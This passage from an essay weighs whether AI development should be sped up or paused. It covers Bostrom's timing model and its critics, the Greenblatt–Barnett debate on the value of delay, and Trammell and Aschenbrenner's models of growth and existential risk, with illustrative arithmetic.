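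Another reader reran the simple timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every launch date in Bostrom's original table moved back by at least four years, so even a small concern for future generations is enough to overturn most of the advice to hurry.

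Some critics dispute the size of the benefit. The paper examines what would happen if other medical advances cut death rates, but it doesn't estimate how likely such advances are. Bostrom agrees that progress on ageing without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, though he notes that it has been slow so far. Another critic asks why the 1,400 years would go to everyone rather than to a few thousand billionaires. Others fear outcomes worse than death that the model leaves out, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

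The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy. But he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armies, which would move the work into secret military projects, or the work might shift to less careful countries. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, causing AI to leap forward when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but those leads amount to a few months. A ten-year wait would need governments to agree and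 check on one another, and he thinks this approach carries the most risk of a permanent ban.

### What a year of delay buys

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argued online about how much risk a delay would remove and how much of a reduction would justify it. Greenblatt thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut existential risk from AI by about half, because it would allow much more safety work. Barnett doubted that a delay, even a long and well-timed one, would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

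Greenblatt and Barnett also disagree about how much a year of delay would have to reduce existential risk to be worthwhile. Greenblatt would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Most of that threshold reflects the chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock leaves the world less able to handle AI carefully. If the only harm from delay were the deaths that earlier AI might have prevented, his threshold would fall to 0.002 points, because he gives great weight to the long-term future. He guessed that most people's values imply a threshold close to 0.1 points, while Barnett thought 1 point was more accurate.

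Barnett based his figure on how people behave. They spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, governments leave debts to later generations, and birth rates are falling. Greenblatt replied that the same test would show that people hardly mind dying of old age, since societies spend even less on research into ageing. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine slows ageing without being called ageing research, as do campaigns against smoking, and Greenblatt partly agreed. A third participant thought that no government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and suggested 0.01% as the limit.

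People's behaviour is a poor guide to what risk of extinction they would accept to gain a year of AI progress. They have never faced that choice with a known risk, and they neglect many dangers simply because they don't think about them.

The factual disagreement matters more than the one about values. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and a five-year pause halves it. The risk then falls by one percentage point for each year of delay. That just meets the minimum reduction that, according to Barnett, most people would require to accept a year's delay, and it is ten times Greenblatt's minimum. Counting only the deaths of people now alive gives a similar answer. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% prevents 415 million expected deaths, while about 325 million people would die of all causes during the five years, and even the best medicine wouldn't have saved all of them.

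The result reverses if the danger is smaller or delay achieves less. If AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a ten-year pause halves it, the pause prevents 83 million expected deaths, while some 680 million people die during the decade. If AI could have saved more than about an eighth of those people without the pause, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Only someone who also counts future generations could then still favour it.

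Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would lower the risk. Greenblatt's factor of two and Barnett's "tiny amount" are both guesses. More time would probably help if researchers used it to study systems close to the dangerous ones and if developers acted on what they found. It would help much less if the pause also stopped this research, or if AI development continued in places that ignore safety. We can't work out which of these would happen from an estimate of the total risk from AI.

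### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Economists have studied a broader version of this argument that covers all technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that earlier models usually treated halting technological development as perfectly safe. But if dangerous technology already exists, halting development leaves people exposed to it indefinitely, and even a small annual risk of extinction eventually adds up to near certainty.

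In their model, growth can lower the total risk in two ways. It brings forward inventions that make people safer, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety, as in Aschenbrenner's original model. Risk may rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth can therefore raise the danger in the next few years and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also note that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. If a level carries a 0.1% annual risk and normally lasts a century, moving through it twice as fast cuts the accumulated risk from about 10% to about 5%.

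This works for state risks, but transition risks behave differently, as a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains. If acceleration only brings dangerous experiments forward, people face the same total risk sooner. If it also makes each experiment more dangerous, the total risk rises. In that case, the safest speed depends on the amount of each kind of risk, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

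A speed above zero can still be slower than the present one. Suppose that at today's pace state risks add up to 2.5% and transition risks to 10%, and let $g$ be the pace of progress relative to today's. Going twice as fast halves the time spent exposed to the state risks. Suppose it also makes each year of experiments four times as dangerous, so that transition risk doubles overall even though the experiments take half as long. The total risk in per cent is then roughly

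$$\frac{2.5}{g}+10g$$

which is lowest at $g=0.5$, half the present pace. Slowing to that pace would cut the total from 12.5% to 10%, and stopping altogether would be the worst choice of all. (These numbers are invented, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that the safest rate may easily be high.)

Their result also concerns speeding up all technology, whereas people who want to hurry AI want to speed up one technology that they admit is dangerous. If AI advances faster while vaccines, inspection and safety research keep their old pace, those protections arrive no earlier relative to the danger. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's original model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that general growth has a similar problem. Yudkowsky thinks that extra researchers and computing power do more to help people build unsafe AI than safe AI,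 so even balanced growth would favor unsafe AI.

The other condition is that someone pays for the extra safety. The model assumes a single planner does this, but competing companies and governments have no such planner. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's original paper written with input from Trammell, raises some strong objections and advises readers not to change their views much because of the original paper. The later versions improve on that paper, but they still don't show whether AI in particular should arrive sooner, because that depends on how quickly AI's own risk falls with time.
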